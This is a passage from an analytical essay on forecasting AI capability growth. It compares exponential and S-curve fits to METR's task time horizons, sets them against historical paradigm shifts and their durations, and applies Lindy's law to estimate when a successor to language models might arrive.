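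*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not test whether METR had hired better specialists for the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

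The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness makes some earlier progress look more impressive than it was, but it cannot explain the fast growth since GPT-5, whose time horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

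### Why the fit looked so good

Ge and colleagues chose the logistic curve that minimised the average squared error in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. A curve that predicts four minutes for a model with a two-minute horizon is off by a factor of two but adds only 4 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 188. If the errors were measured on logarithms of the horizons instead, the error on the two-minute model would count about 50 times as much as the error on GPT-5.

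The fit therefore depended almost entirely on a handful of models from 2024 and 2025. Over such a short period, a rapid exponential, a straight line and the middle of an S-curve look very similar.

Percentage growth would have been a better guide. On a single logistic curve, it falls from the start and reaches half its initial rate at the inflection point, so doubling times can only get longer. But the doubling time for AI task length was getting shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Those estimates are rough, but they were available six months before the logistic forecast.

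The logistic has an average squared error of 27 in the paper's table, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this does not show which would better predict the next model. Ge and colleagues measured the error on the same 15 points they had used for the fit. The logistic also had three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. In addition, METR had fitted its line to logarithms, so its fit was not designed to minimise squared error in minutes, the measure used in the table. Ge and colleagues acknowledged all of this, and explained that there were too few models to hold some back for a test.

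### Deciding the number of components in advance

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about technologies that have several components, each with its own S-curve. Overall performance is the product of k logistic curves with ceilings of 1, whose inflection points are α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Long before its inflection point, each component grows at a rate of about 1 per unit of time, and long after it, at about 0. The growth rates of the components add up, so the growth rate of the whole is roughly the number of components that have not yet saturated. This table uses α = 4:

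| Time | Growth rate with three components | Growth rate with four components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.98 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

By time 14, growth has almost stopped with three components but is still exponential with four. The theorem correctly proves that growth must end once the last component saturates, but the modeler has to specify which component is last. Ge and colleagues chose two components, base models and reasoning, so their model had to level off when reasoning did.

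METR's data could not show whether two was the right number of components. In the fitted model, reasoning enters as a factor of 1 + γ2 × r, which equals 1 for every AI model released before reasoning existed. A third component would enter the same way, as 1 + γ3 × s, and would not affect the data until someone invented it. If γ3 were 9, it would eventually raise the ceiling tenfold. An analyst who had fitted a base-only model in the summer of 2024 would have missed reasoning for the same reason.

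Ge and colleagues accept this. They write that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, and that judging this requires knowledge of the field. They fairly read METR's line as a bet that breakthroughs will keep coming. The exponential, like the plateau, depends on an assumption about inventions that nobody has made yet.

### Early data and the ceiling

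The trouble is not specific to AI. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed why the early part of almost any S-curve gives little information about its ceiling. They wrote the slope of an S-curve as:

y' = k × H(y) × y

Here k is the initial growth rate and H is the damping factor, which falls from 1 when y is zero to 0 when y reaches the ceiling L. For the logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L. While y is small, H is close to 1 whatever its later shape, so the slope is about k × y. Early data therefore give a good estimate of k but almost no information about H, which alone determines the ceiling.

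In some families of curves, early data contain no information about the ceiling at all. One of their examples uses this damping:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Until y reaches L/2, H is exactly 1 and growth is purely exponential. Damping then sets in, and L/2 is also the inflection point. Suppose that y starts at 1 and at first doubles every period:

| Periods | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
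|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 62 | 64 |

After two periods, even perfect measurements could not tell the three curves apart. After five periods, they could rule out a ceiling of 10 but could not distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000.

An ordinary logistic curve starts to bend earlier, so perfect data would reveal its ceiling, but real data are noisy. Two logistic curves can begin with the same exponential growth but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours. When the pure exponential would have reached 16 hours, the first curve is at 13.8 hours and the second at 15.7. The tenfold difference in ceiling changes the value at that point by 12%, and METR's March 2026 correction reduced some horizons by more than that.

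Sandberg and colleagues ran a similar test by simulation. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, sampled it at five times before the inflection point and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true values at the first three points were all below 0.05, so the errors were often larger than the values themselves. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the method look better than it is, because the estimates started from the assumption that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the middle of that range is the true value.

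### The inflection point that follows the forecaster

Fitted S-curves also tend to place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as each batch of cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived at about day 20, each fit placed it close to the date of the forecast, so the estimate kept moving later.

If a logistic curve's inflection point is at the present, its ceiling is about twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards that figure, and that the true ceiling is often much higher. They suggest treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping sets in early and then weakens. The AI forecast fits this pattern, with inflection points in June 2025 and June 2026, eight months before publication and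 four months after.

Forecasts of peak oil repeated the error for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a bell-shaped curve, which had often described single regions well, to predict that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters kept announcing that the peak was close while production went on rising. The total that companies could extract changed with prices and techniques, much as the limits of lithography had changed, so the forecasts failed even though oil, a finite resource with good records, should have been a favourable case.

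S-curve forecasts of COVID-19 failed much faster. Logistic curves described the early Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect. A July 2020 study predicted that the pandemic would peak that October after a total of 14 million infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

People make the same mistake without fitting a curve. Astral Codex Ten collects official forecasts that showed new solar installations levelling off, year after year, while actual installations kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would soon level off in countries where they continued to fall. These are selected failures, and nobody has counted the levelling-off forecasts that came true.

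Logistic forecasts can work when outside information makes up for the missing data. The most useful is an independent figure for the ceiling. A disease cannot infect more people than the population contains, and a telephone company can count the households that might want a line. If each infected person would infect three others and the population mixes evenly, herd immunity comes when two-thirds are immune. A known growth rate also helps, as do data that extend past the inflection point. If the curve is known to be symmetric, its ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point.

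Time horizons met none of these conditions in February 2026. There was no known upper limit on the length of tasks AI could complete, and percentage growth had not slowed. METR gives similar reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no slowdown, and small changes in data from the first half of an S-curve produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Evidence of acceleration

A fairer comparison would test each curve on models that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for eight kinds of curve and four measures of AI capability: METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, a general index that combines many tests, a mathematics index, and a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its prediction errors on the following six months of data, then added one more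 observation to the early data and repeated the process.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fitted the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI thus agrees with Ge and colleagues that reasoning was a separate source of growth, which looks like a reset in Foster's theory. It found no sign that this growth was running out.

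None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the comparison could not have favoured an S-curve. But two could change slope and would have shown any clear slowdown. The researchers already knew that reasoning models had mattered when they chose where to divide the data, which gave the pair of lines an advantage. WeirdML showed steady progress with no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained for such conditions. The other measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

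In the autumn of 2026, METR found evidence of a further acceleration. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

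Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

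Progress can also speed up each year without higher returns to research. METR guessed that AI labour accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, most of the change came from extra effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the speed-up came instead from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. That would be a rise in returns. The more of the acceleration AI labour explains, the less is left for higher returns to explain. METR also looked for signs of the top of an S-curve. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

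### Extending an exponential too far

An exponential curve has no ceiling, so extending it far enough will give an absurd answer. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from 40 hours to about 400 hours in one year and four million in five. Four million hours is about 2,000 years of work for one person.

Task length may stop being a meaningful measure before then. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a project of many months is usually a collection of shorter tasks that a team can share. If AI agents could divide work the same way, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

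Forecasters have also overshot in the short run. Greenblatt thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two that month. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She raised her guess to over 100 hours after the result for Opus 4.6. The work-week horizon that METR reported in November is at the upper end of her January range, and at the current doubling time, horizons would not reach 100 hours until about April 2027. On 6 November, two weeks before METR's report, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

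Progress on METR's tasks may also not carry over well to other work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is rarely true of a job. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added more open-ended tasks to METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

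*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on AI performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap is not surprising, because real work is messier than METR's tasks, and a constant gap would not change the growth rate. But Naam also finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons.

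## The cases compared: how long paradigms lasted and when successors overtook them

METR's record of AI task length starts in 2019, so it is too short to cover a paradigm from rise to replacement, unlike most of the older cases. This table compares the older cases with the changes of approach in AI and adds two successors that failed. Bento and Wilson's (2016) *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* gives the date of the first steam vessel. Brackets show the measure or market that a date refers to.

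| Old approach → successor | Successor first shown | First crossover | Successor dominant | Where the old approach survived | Had the old approach stalled before the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail → steam | 1776 | About 1855 (bulk cargo, North Sea) | Early 1870s (new British ships) | Longest routes, until about 1895 | No |
| Piston engines → jets | 1937 | By 1944 (top speed) | 1960s (main airline routes) | Light aircraft, air racing | No |
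| Ultraviolet → EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 (chips on sale) | By 2025 (most advanced chips) | Less demanding layers | No, but experts expected it to |
| Cathode-ray tubes → LCD monitors | 1967 (on sale) | 1996 (resolution) | 2001 (resolution) | Almost nowhere | No |
| Symbolic AI → neural networks | 1957 | 2012 (image recognition) | 2010s | Proof checking, tree search | No |
| Rule-based → statistical translation | About 1990 | 2005 (Arabic and Chinese) | 2007 (Google Translate) | Languages with little text | Unclear |
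| Statistical → neural translation | 2013–14 | 2015 (English to German) | 2016 | Small data sets, for a time | Unclear |
| Dedicated translation systems → general language models | 2020 | 2024 (most WMT pairs) | 2025 | Some specialist services | No sign of it |
| Ultraviolet → X-ray lithography | Before 1970 (investment) | Never | Never | Everywhere | No, but experts expected it to |
| Semiconductors → superconducting computers | 1964 (IBM project) | Never | Never | Everywhere | No, but physicists expected it to |

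In all ten cases, work on the successor began before the old approach had clearly stalled. Rule-based translation comes closest to an exception, because the ALPAC report condemned its quality in 1966, but the European Commission was still buying a rule-based system ten years later. This order fits Foster, who expected attackers to move early, better than Kuhn, who thought trouble came first.

Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, quotes a similar finding by Cooper and Schendel. In seven threatened industries, including steam locomotives, vacuum tubes and fountain pens, they found that sales of the old technology could keep growing for a few years after the new one appeared. Utterback adds that threatened firms put most of their money into the old technology, which reaches its peak only after the threat has become serious.

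This test is easy for Foster to pass, though. In any large field a few people are usually working on an alternative, so some kind of search will nearly always come before the slowdown. Decline may have more effect on how many people join them and how much money they get, as when Germany turned to mass-producing jets. Forecasts of a limit helped start both failed searches in the table as well as Whittle's successful one, so they can evidently prompt a search but are a poor guide to whether it will succeed.

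### How long leaders led and how long successors waited

The time an approach leads before a successor overtakes it is easy to confuse with the time the successor takes to get from its first working version to that crossover.

| Change | Years the old approach led | Years from the successor's first version to crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated translation systems → general language models | 9 | 4 |
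| Statistical → neural translation | 10 | 1–2 |
| Rule-based → statistical translation | 35 | 15 |
| Piston engines → jets | 41 | 7 |
| Symbolic AI → neural networks | About 42 | 55 |
| Ultraviolet → EUV lithography | At least 57 | 33 |
| Cathode-ray tubes → LCD monitors | 67 | 29 |
| Sail → steam | Centuries | 79 |

The middle column starts the count for piston engines at the first powered flight in 1903, for ultraviolet lithography at the earliest machines in Henderson's study in 1962, and for symbolic AI at about 1970, when it was overtaking the early neural networks in citations. Any of these starting dates could be several years earlier or later.

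In every case except symbolic AI, the old approach led for longer than its successor took to overtake it after being invented. This is partly because most successors were invented while the old approach was already in the lead, so the time they took to overtake it was only part of that lead. Neural networks are the exception because Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron before symbolic AI took the lead.

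It is more informative to compare when each successor appeared during the old approach's lead. Statistical translation, general language models, LCDs and EUV lithography had existed for between 43% and 58% of that lead. Jets and neural translation appeared much later. Around the middle of a paradigm's lead, therefore, its successor was often already in a laboratory or even on sale, though nobody could easily have distinguished it from the ideas that would fail.

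### Old ideas that waited for something else

Several of these successors needed inputs that did not yet exist. Marine steam engines needed surface condensers and better boilers, statistical translation needed machine-readable parallel text, and neural networks needed large datasets and much faster computers. None of these came mainly from people trying to replace the older approach.

Some energy technologies took even longer to commercialise. According to Bento and Wilson, the first wind turbine to generate electricity was built in 1887, but commercial series production didn't begin until 1977, by Danish firms. An electric tricycle ran in 1891, and series production of electric bicycles began in 1970. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) traces solar power back to the 1870s, when scientists established that light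 could produce a current in selenium. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954, and grid-connected panels reached the German market 37 years later.

Much of the delay before a new technology spreads often comes before it reaches the market. Bento and Wilson cite a study by Agarwal and Bayus of 30 new products in the United States, which took an average of 30 years to get from invention to market and another 14 before sales took off. Gross and colleagues found a more even split, with a median of 18 years before market introduction and 18 after it. Cooper and Schendel found that a new technology typically outsold the old one five to 14 years after its introduction. The slowest successful change of lithography machines, at 11 years, falls within that range. Liquid-crystal displays took longer, as firms had been selling them for 29 years before they first passed tubes in resolution.

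Urgent demand can shorten the process. Three of the fastest technologies in Bento and Wilson's sample were catalytic cracking in oil refineries (four years), jet airliners (seven) and nuclear power (13). Bento and Wilson attribute this speed to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their patents. The link is less direct for jets, because the seven years start with the Comet airliner in 1952, after wartime spending had paid for the earlier engineering.

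### Typical durations in larger samples

Measurements of how long new technologies take or last range from a few years to more than half a century. Much of the difference comes from what researchers count and when they start and stop counting. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, studies the largest scale, revolutions that reorganise whole economies, while Adner and Kapoor study one of the smallest, generations of a single kind of machine.

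| Study | Sample | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adner and Kapoor | 10 new generations of lithography machines | First sale | New machines outsell old ones | 3 on average in the easiest cases, 11 in the slowest, and some never |
| Bento and Wilson | 16 energy technologies | First unit of a commercial series | 2.5% of the potential market | Mean 22, range 4–85 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | First laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | Median 32, range 20–69 |
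| Perez | 5 technological revolutions | One event for each | Next revolution's event | 58, 46, 33 and 63 |

The measured duration depends heavily on the end point chosen, as the car shows. Bento and Wilson measured 23 years and Gross and colleagues measured 69, though both studied the American market and started from nearly the same year (1888 and 1885). Bento and Wilson stopped counting when 2.5% of the potential market had bought a car. Gross and colleagues stopped when the number of cars in use reached 20% of its peak. Because that number was still growing, they used the latest figure as the peak, so a higher future peak would lengthen the 69 years.

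Bento and Wilson measured the formative phase, their term for the period in which a technology becomes ready for wide use. This phase can end long before the technology overtakes its predecessor. They date its end for steamships to 1830, when steam reached 2.5% of American merchant tonnage, about 25 years before it could compete for bulk cargo even on the North Sea. When they measured each technology's phase from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible end, the average length rose from 22 years to 75.

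Bento and Wilson's sample is so small that one unusual case, the stationary steam engine, which took 85 years, raises the average from 18 to 22 years. Their main finding is that technologies that simply replace an existing product mature faster (17 years) than those that need new habits or infrastructure (31 years). Most of that gap comes from the steam engine, without which the second figure falls to about 20 years. They call the result only indicative and tested it at an 80% confidence level.

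Perez's revolutions begin in 1771 with Arkwright's cotton mill, in 1829 with the trial of the *Rocket* locomotive, in 1875 with Carnegie's steel plant, in 1908 with the Model T and in 1971 with Intel's microprocessor. The gaps average 50 years, but the longest is nearly twice the shortest, and each depends on which events are chosen to mark the revolutions. Dating the last revolution from the invention of the transistor in 1947 would cut the final gap from 63 years to 39. Perez's theory does not require a regular interval, because it concerns how each revolution spreads and, unlike the long-wave theories, is not meant to explain upswings and downswings in economic growth.

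It is also unclear whether paradigms are getting shorter. The leads in machine translation fell from 35 years to ten and then nine, but Perez's gaps show no such trend, and Bento and Wilson found no shortening of formative phases. Gross and colleagues found that newer products in their sample spread faster, but they warn that their method may exaggerate this, since a product whose use is still growing reaches 20% of its current use sooner than 20% of its eventual peak.

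### Ferment and incremental change

Anderson and Tushman divided the life of a technology differently in their 1990 paper *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*. A breakthrough, which they call a discontinuity, starts an "era of ferment" in which rival designs compete. That era ends when one design becomes dominant, and an era of incremental change follows until the next breakthrough. They traced this cycle in cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982.

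Utterback's list of breakthroughs, which draws on their work, gives a rough idea of how long a full cycle lasted. It includes at least four in cement (about one every 23 years) and three in minicomputers (about one every eight years). They expected the period of ferment to last longer after a breakthrough that made existing skills obsolete than after one that built on those skills, and they found that its length did depend on the type of breakthrough.

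They found that the breakthrough itself never became the dominant design, and that dominant designs lagged behind the best performance available at the time. A successor can therefore overtake the older technology on performance in one form and take over the market later in another, less advanced form, which complicates any table of dates.

They also disagree with the standard S-curve about when progress is fastest. Perez describes improvement as slow at first and rapid once a dominant design is established. Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress in their three industries came during ferment, before the design had settled. Part of the disagreement may come from how they treated the initial breakthrough. They had predicted that most improvement would fall outside the era of incremental change, which includes any sudden jump in performance from the breakthrough itself.

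### Components, products and economies

Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, describe technologies as nested cycles, with parts changing inside products that stay the same. In cars, one scholar dates the internal combustion engine's victory over steam and electricity to 1902 and that of its V-8 version to the 1930s. Both are dominant designs, but the V-8 is one way of applying the principle of internal combustion. Murmann and Frenken point out that the similarity between products depends on the level of detail, from the finest, at which no two are alike, to the coarsest, at which all are.

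In chip-making, how long a paradigm lasts depends on the level at which it is measured. A new generation of optical lithography machines took over about every five years between 1972 and 2009. Ultraviolet lithography as a whole led for at least 57 years. The revolution that Perez dates from the microprocessor has lasted 55 years and has no successor on Perez's list. Averaging these figures would not help predict the next machine, kind of lithography or revolution.

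The same problem affects AI. The current paradigm in machine translation has led for 11 years, or for two if general language models count as a new paradigm.

A rule for identifying paradigms can also set a minimum for how long they last. Anderson and Tushman counted a design as dominant only if it took more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years. Under this rule, a field that changed its approach every three years would seem to have no dominant designs. General language models first won most of the WMT language pairs in 2024, so they could not yet qualify.

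### Failures and survivors missing from the lists

Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, largely because good data existed for successful ones. Bento and Wilson included only technologies that had reached a mass market, and suggested that later research study failures. Their figures therefore describe how long successful technologies took, which is different from how long a new technology can be expected to take.

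Studying only the challengers that won can greatly understate how long overtaking takes. If every challenger has a 2% chance each year of overtaking the leader, the average wait is 50 years. A researcher who looks back after 30 years and studies only the winners will find about 45% of the challengers, with an average wait of less than 14 years. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the winners' records, and the bias would be worse if some challengers had no chance of ever winning.

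Successors overtake existing technologies less often in samples that include failures. Three of Adner and Kapoor's ten generations never took over, and most of the technologies in Sood and Tellis's data that started below the best existing one had not overtaken it when the records ended. The pattern of an old idea succeeding once a missing input becomes available is also a product of selection, because people rarely write the history of old ideas that still lack the input they need.

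Paradigms that nobody has replaced are missing for a similar reason, since a list of replacements includes a technology only after it has lost its lead. All eight leads in the second table above have ended. Jets have dominated the main airline routes for about 60 years, longer than most of those leads lasted, but the table doesn't list them as an old approach because nothing has overtaken them.

Leaving out paradigms that still lead makes paradigms look shorter-lived than they are. If three paradigms lasted 10, 20 and 30 years and two others still lead after 60, the three that ended lasted 20 years on average. But all five led for a combined 180 years and were replaced three times, or once every 60 years. Sixty years is the better estimate of how long a paradigm lasts if the chance of replacement is the same every year, but it would be too high if the two survivors are close to losing their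 lead.

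## How long the present approach to AI might last

A forecaster can also ignore older technologies and use only the age of the present approach, as Scott Alexander did in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He was answering people who believe that large language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They often conclude that AGI must be far away because someone would first have to invent a new paradigm. Alexander replied that the new paradigm might come within a few years.

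### Lindy's law

The estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something with an unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. For a process of age a, the chance that it ends within t more years is:

t / (a + t)

Alexander counts the transformer as nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. He dates deep learning to 2010, which makes it sixteen years old, so an advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years.

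The formula assumes that the forecaster looks at the process at a random moment in its life. That moment has a 25% chance of falling in the last quarter, when the time left is at most a third of the time already gone. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with geysers. A visitor would be extraordinarily lucky to see a geyser erupt in the next hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but would have a good chance if it last erupted ten minutes ago.

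Checking the law's forecasts against a past paradigm's complete lead doesn't test the law, because the forecasts will look accurate however long the lead lasted. Statistical translation, for example, led its field for ten years. If someone had applied the law every month of that decade, the lead would have ended before the 25% point in a quarter of the forecasts, all of them from the last two and a half years. But a forecaster can't use the law to tell whether a lead is in its first quarter or its last.

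The law also takes only age into account. In 1855, when steamers were starting to compete for bulk cargo on the North Sea, sail had been in use for at least 3,000 years, so the law would have given it a 25% chance of being replaced within the next thousand years. Alexander recommends the law only as a default for people who don't understand the process, and prefers to use knowledge of data centres and research where it exists.

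Under Lindy's law, the average wait for an advance as large as the transformer is infinite, because the chance of a very long wait shrinks so slowly. There would be an 8% chance that no such advance had arrived after 100 years. Each year without one would add a year to the median remaining wait. If decline in an old paradigm brings on the next, each year would shorten the wait instead.

The estimate depends most on which advance the forecaster counts as the last. Alexander's list of landmarks continues after the transformer, with chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If the present approach is dated from 2024, it is two years old and the 25% point is only eight months away, in about January 2027.

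### A constant rate of arrival

Alexander's landmarks also allow a different calculation. The list starts with neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. If such advances arrive at random at a constant rate, with an average gap of m years, the chance of another within t years is:

1 − exp(−t/m)

If the first landmark is the perceptron of 1957, the five gaps between landmarks span 67 years and average 13.4 years. The three gaps since 2010 average 4.7 years.

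| Assumption | Chance of an advance within 3 years | Years until the chance reaches 25% | Chance of none in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, from deep learning (2010) | 16% | 5.3 | 35% |
| Lindy's law, from the transformer (2017) | 25% | 3.0 | 23% |
| Lindy's law, from reasoning models (2024) | 60% | 0.7 | 6% |
| Constant rate, all gaps since 1957 | 20% | 3.9 | 11% |
| Constant rate, gaps since 2010 | 47% | 1.3 | 0.2% |

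The constant-rate figures leave out the two years since 2024, in which Alexander lists no new landmark. Including them lowers the 47% to 43% and hardly changes the 20%.

Advances seem to be coming faster, but the list is weak evidence of it. One 43-year gap takes up most of the record, but a gap that dominant would occur about 8% of the time even if the rate were constant. Alexander also chose landmarks that led to today's language models. A list drawn up in 1988 would have included expert systems and the neural-network revival of the mid-1980s, leaving no long gap before 2010. Recent entries may also look larger now than they will in twenty years. If chatbots and reasoning models are too small to count, there have been three advances in the 69 years since 1957, which gives a 12% chance of another within three years.

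The table also gives the chance that an advance arrives, not the chance that the present approach ends. Chatbots and reasoning models, for example, extended the transformer without replacing it. Even a real successor would need time to overtake the present approach. In the older cases, this took anywhere from a year or two to several decades.

### Whether a successor is already available

Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that laboratories have little reason to risk money on a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stopped improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the alternatives they already had, and then progress would resume from where it had stopped. This is a version of induced arrival in which the search is very short.

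The older cases support part of the argument, because a paradigm's eventual successor had often been invented by about the middle of that paradigm's lead. But IBM also worked for years on X-ray lithography and superconducting computers, and neither replaced the existing technology. Having many alternatives helps only if one of them works, and several critics of language models think the necessary idea is still missing.

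Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagree about how much would have to change to reach AGI. As Alexander summarises their views, LeCun thinks the first AGI might use deep learning but not language models, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The relevant age for Lindy's law is probably the transformer's nine years if LeCun is right, though deep learning's sixteen may be closer if Marcus is.

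Steven Byrnes expects a major break from the present approach. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that whatever developers add to language models, they will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially everything. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet found, and cites the human cortex as proof that it exists. In his view, the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design fits in a small genome, yet people have used it to invent farming and rockets, which evolution never prepared them for.

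Although the cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible, it does little to show that laboratories could quickly switch to one. Byrnes says neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, which decades of research and billions of dollars have not resolved. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away but admits he does not really know. In the LessWrong discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within ten years, even if language models fail. Another replied that the computing power for suitable experiments had only recently become cheap.

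Ilya Sutskever, who worked on Google's early neural translation system and later founded the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), also thinks something is missing. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought a hundred times more computing power would make a difference but not transform everything. The underlying problem, in his view, was that models generalise much worse than people do. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt.

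Sutskever claimed to have ideas about the missing principle but would not discuss them. He also thought that scaling had drawn everyone into the same work, leaving the industry with "more companies than ideas". If so, laboratories may have few serious alternatives to try when scaling stalls. SSI has a commercial interest in this view, since it has less money than the largest laboratories and is betting on a different approach. In the year after the interview, language models improved faster than before, so if scaling has a limit, the field had not reached it in 2025.

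Some people who expect rapid progress name similar weaknesses. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most supposed limits of the current paradigm, because researchers have spent ten years overcoming them. But he finds two plausible: models do not keep learning while in use, and they need far more data than people do. *A Bear Case*, a forecast on LessWrong, predicts that language models will keep improving but that none of the known ways of improving them will be enough for AGI.

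Nobody knows whether developers can fix these weaknesses without replacing language models. Byrnes believes they cannot make a language model truly keep learning, according to a reader's quotation on Astral Codex Ten. If they can, the change might resemble the arrival of reasoning models, which kept the transformer, and historians might again disagree about whether it was a new paradigm.

### AI as a researcher

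Discoveries may get harder as a field uses up the easy ones. Alexander thinks that growing numbers of researchers have roughly offset this in the past, keeping the interval between advances fairly steady. AI research is now growing unusually fast, and AI systems have begun to do some of it, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law suggests. With an average gap of 13.4 years, the chance of an advance within three years is 20%. If the rate of advances starts at that level and doubles every two years, the chance rises to about a third.

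That assumes the extra effort goes into looking for new approaches. So far, the clearest gains from AI are in improving the existing approach. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a model-training program with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot, and the task had a single score to improve.

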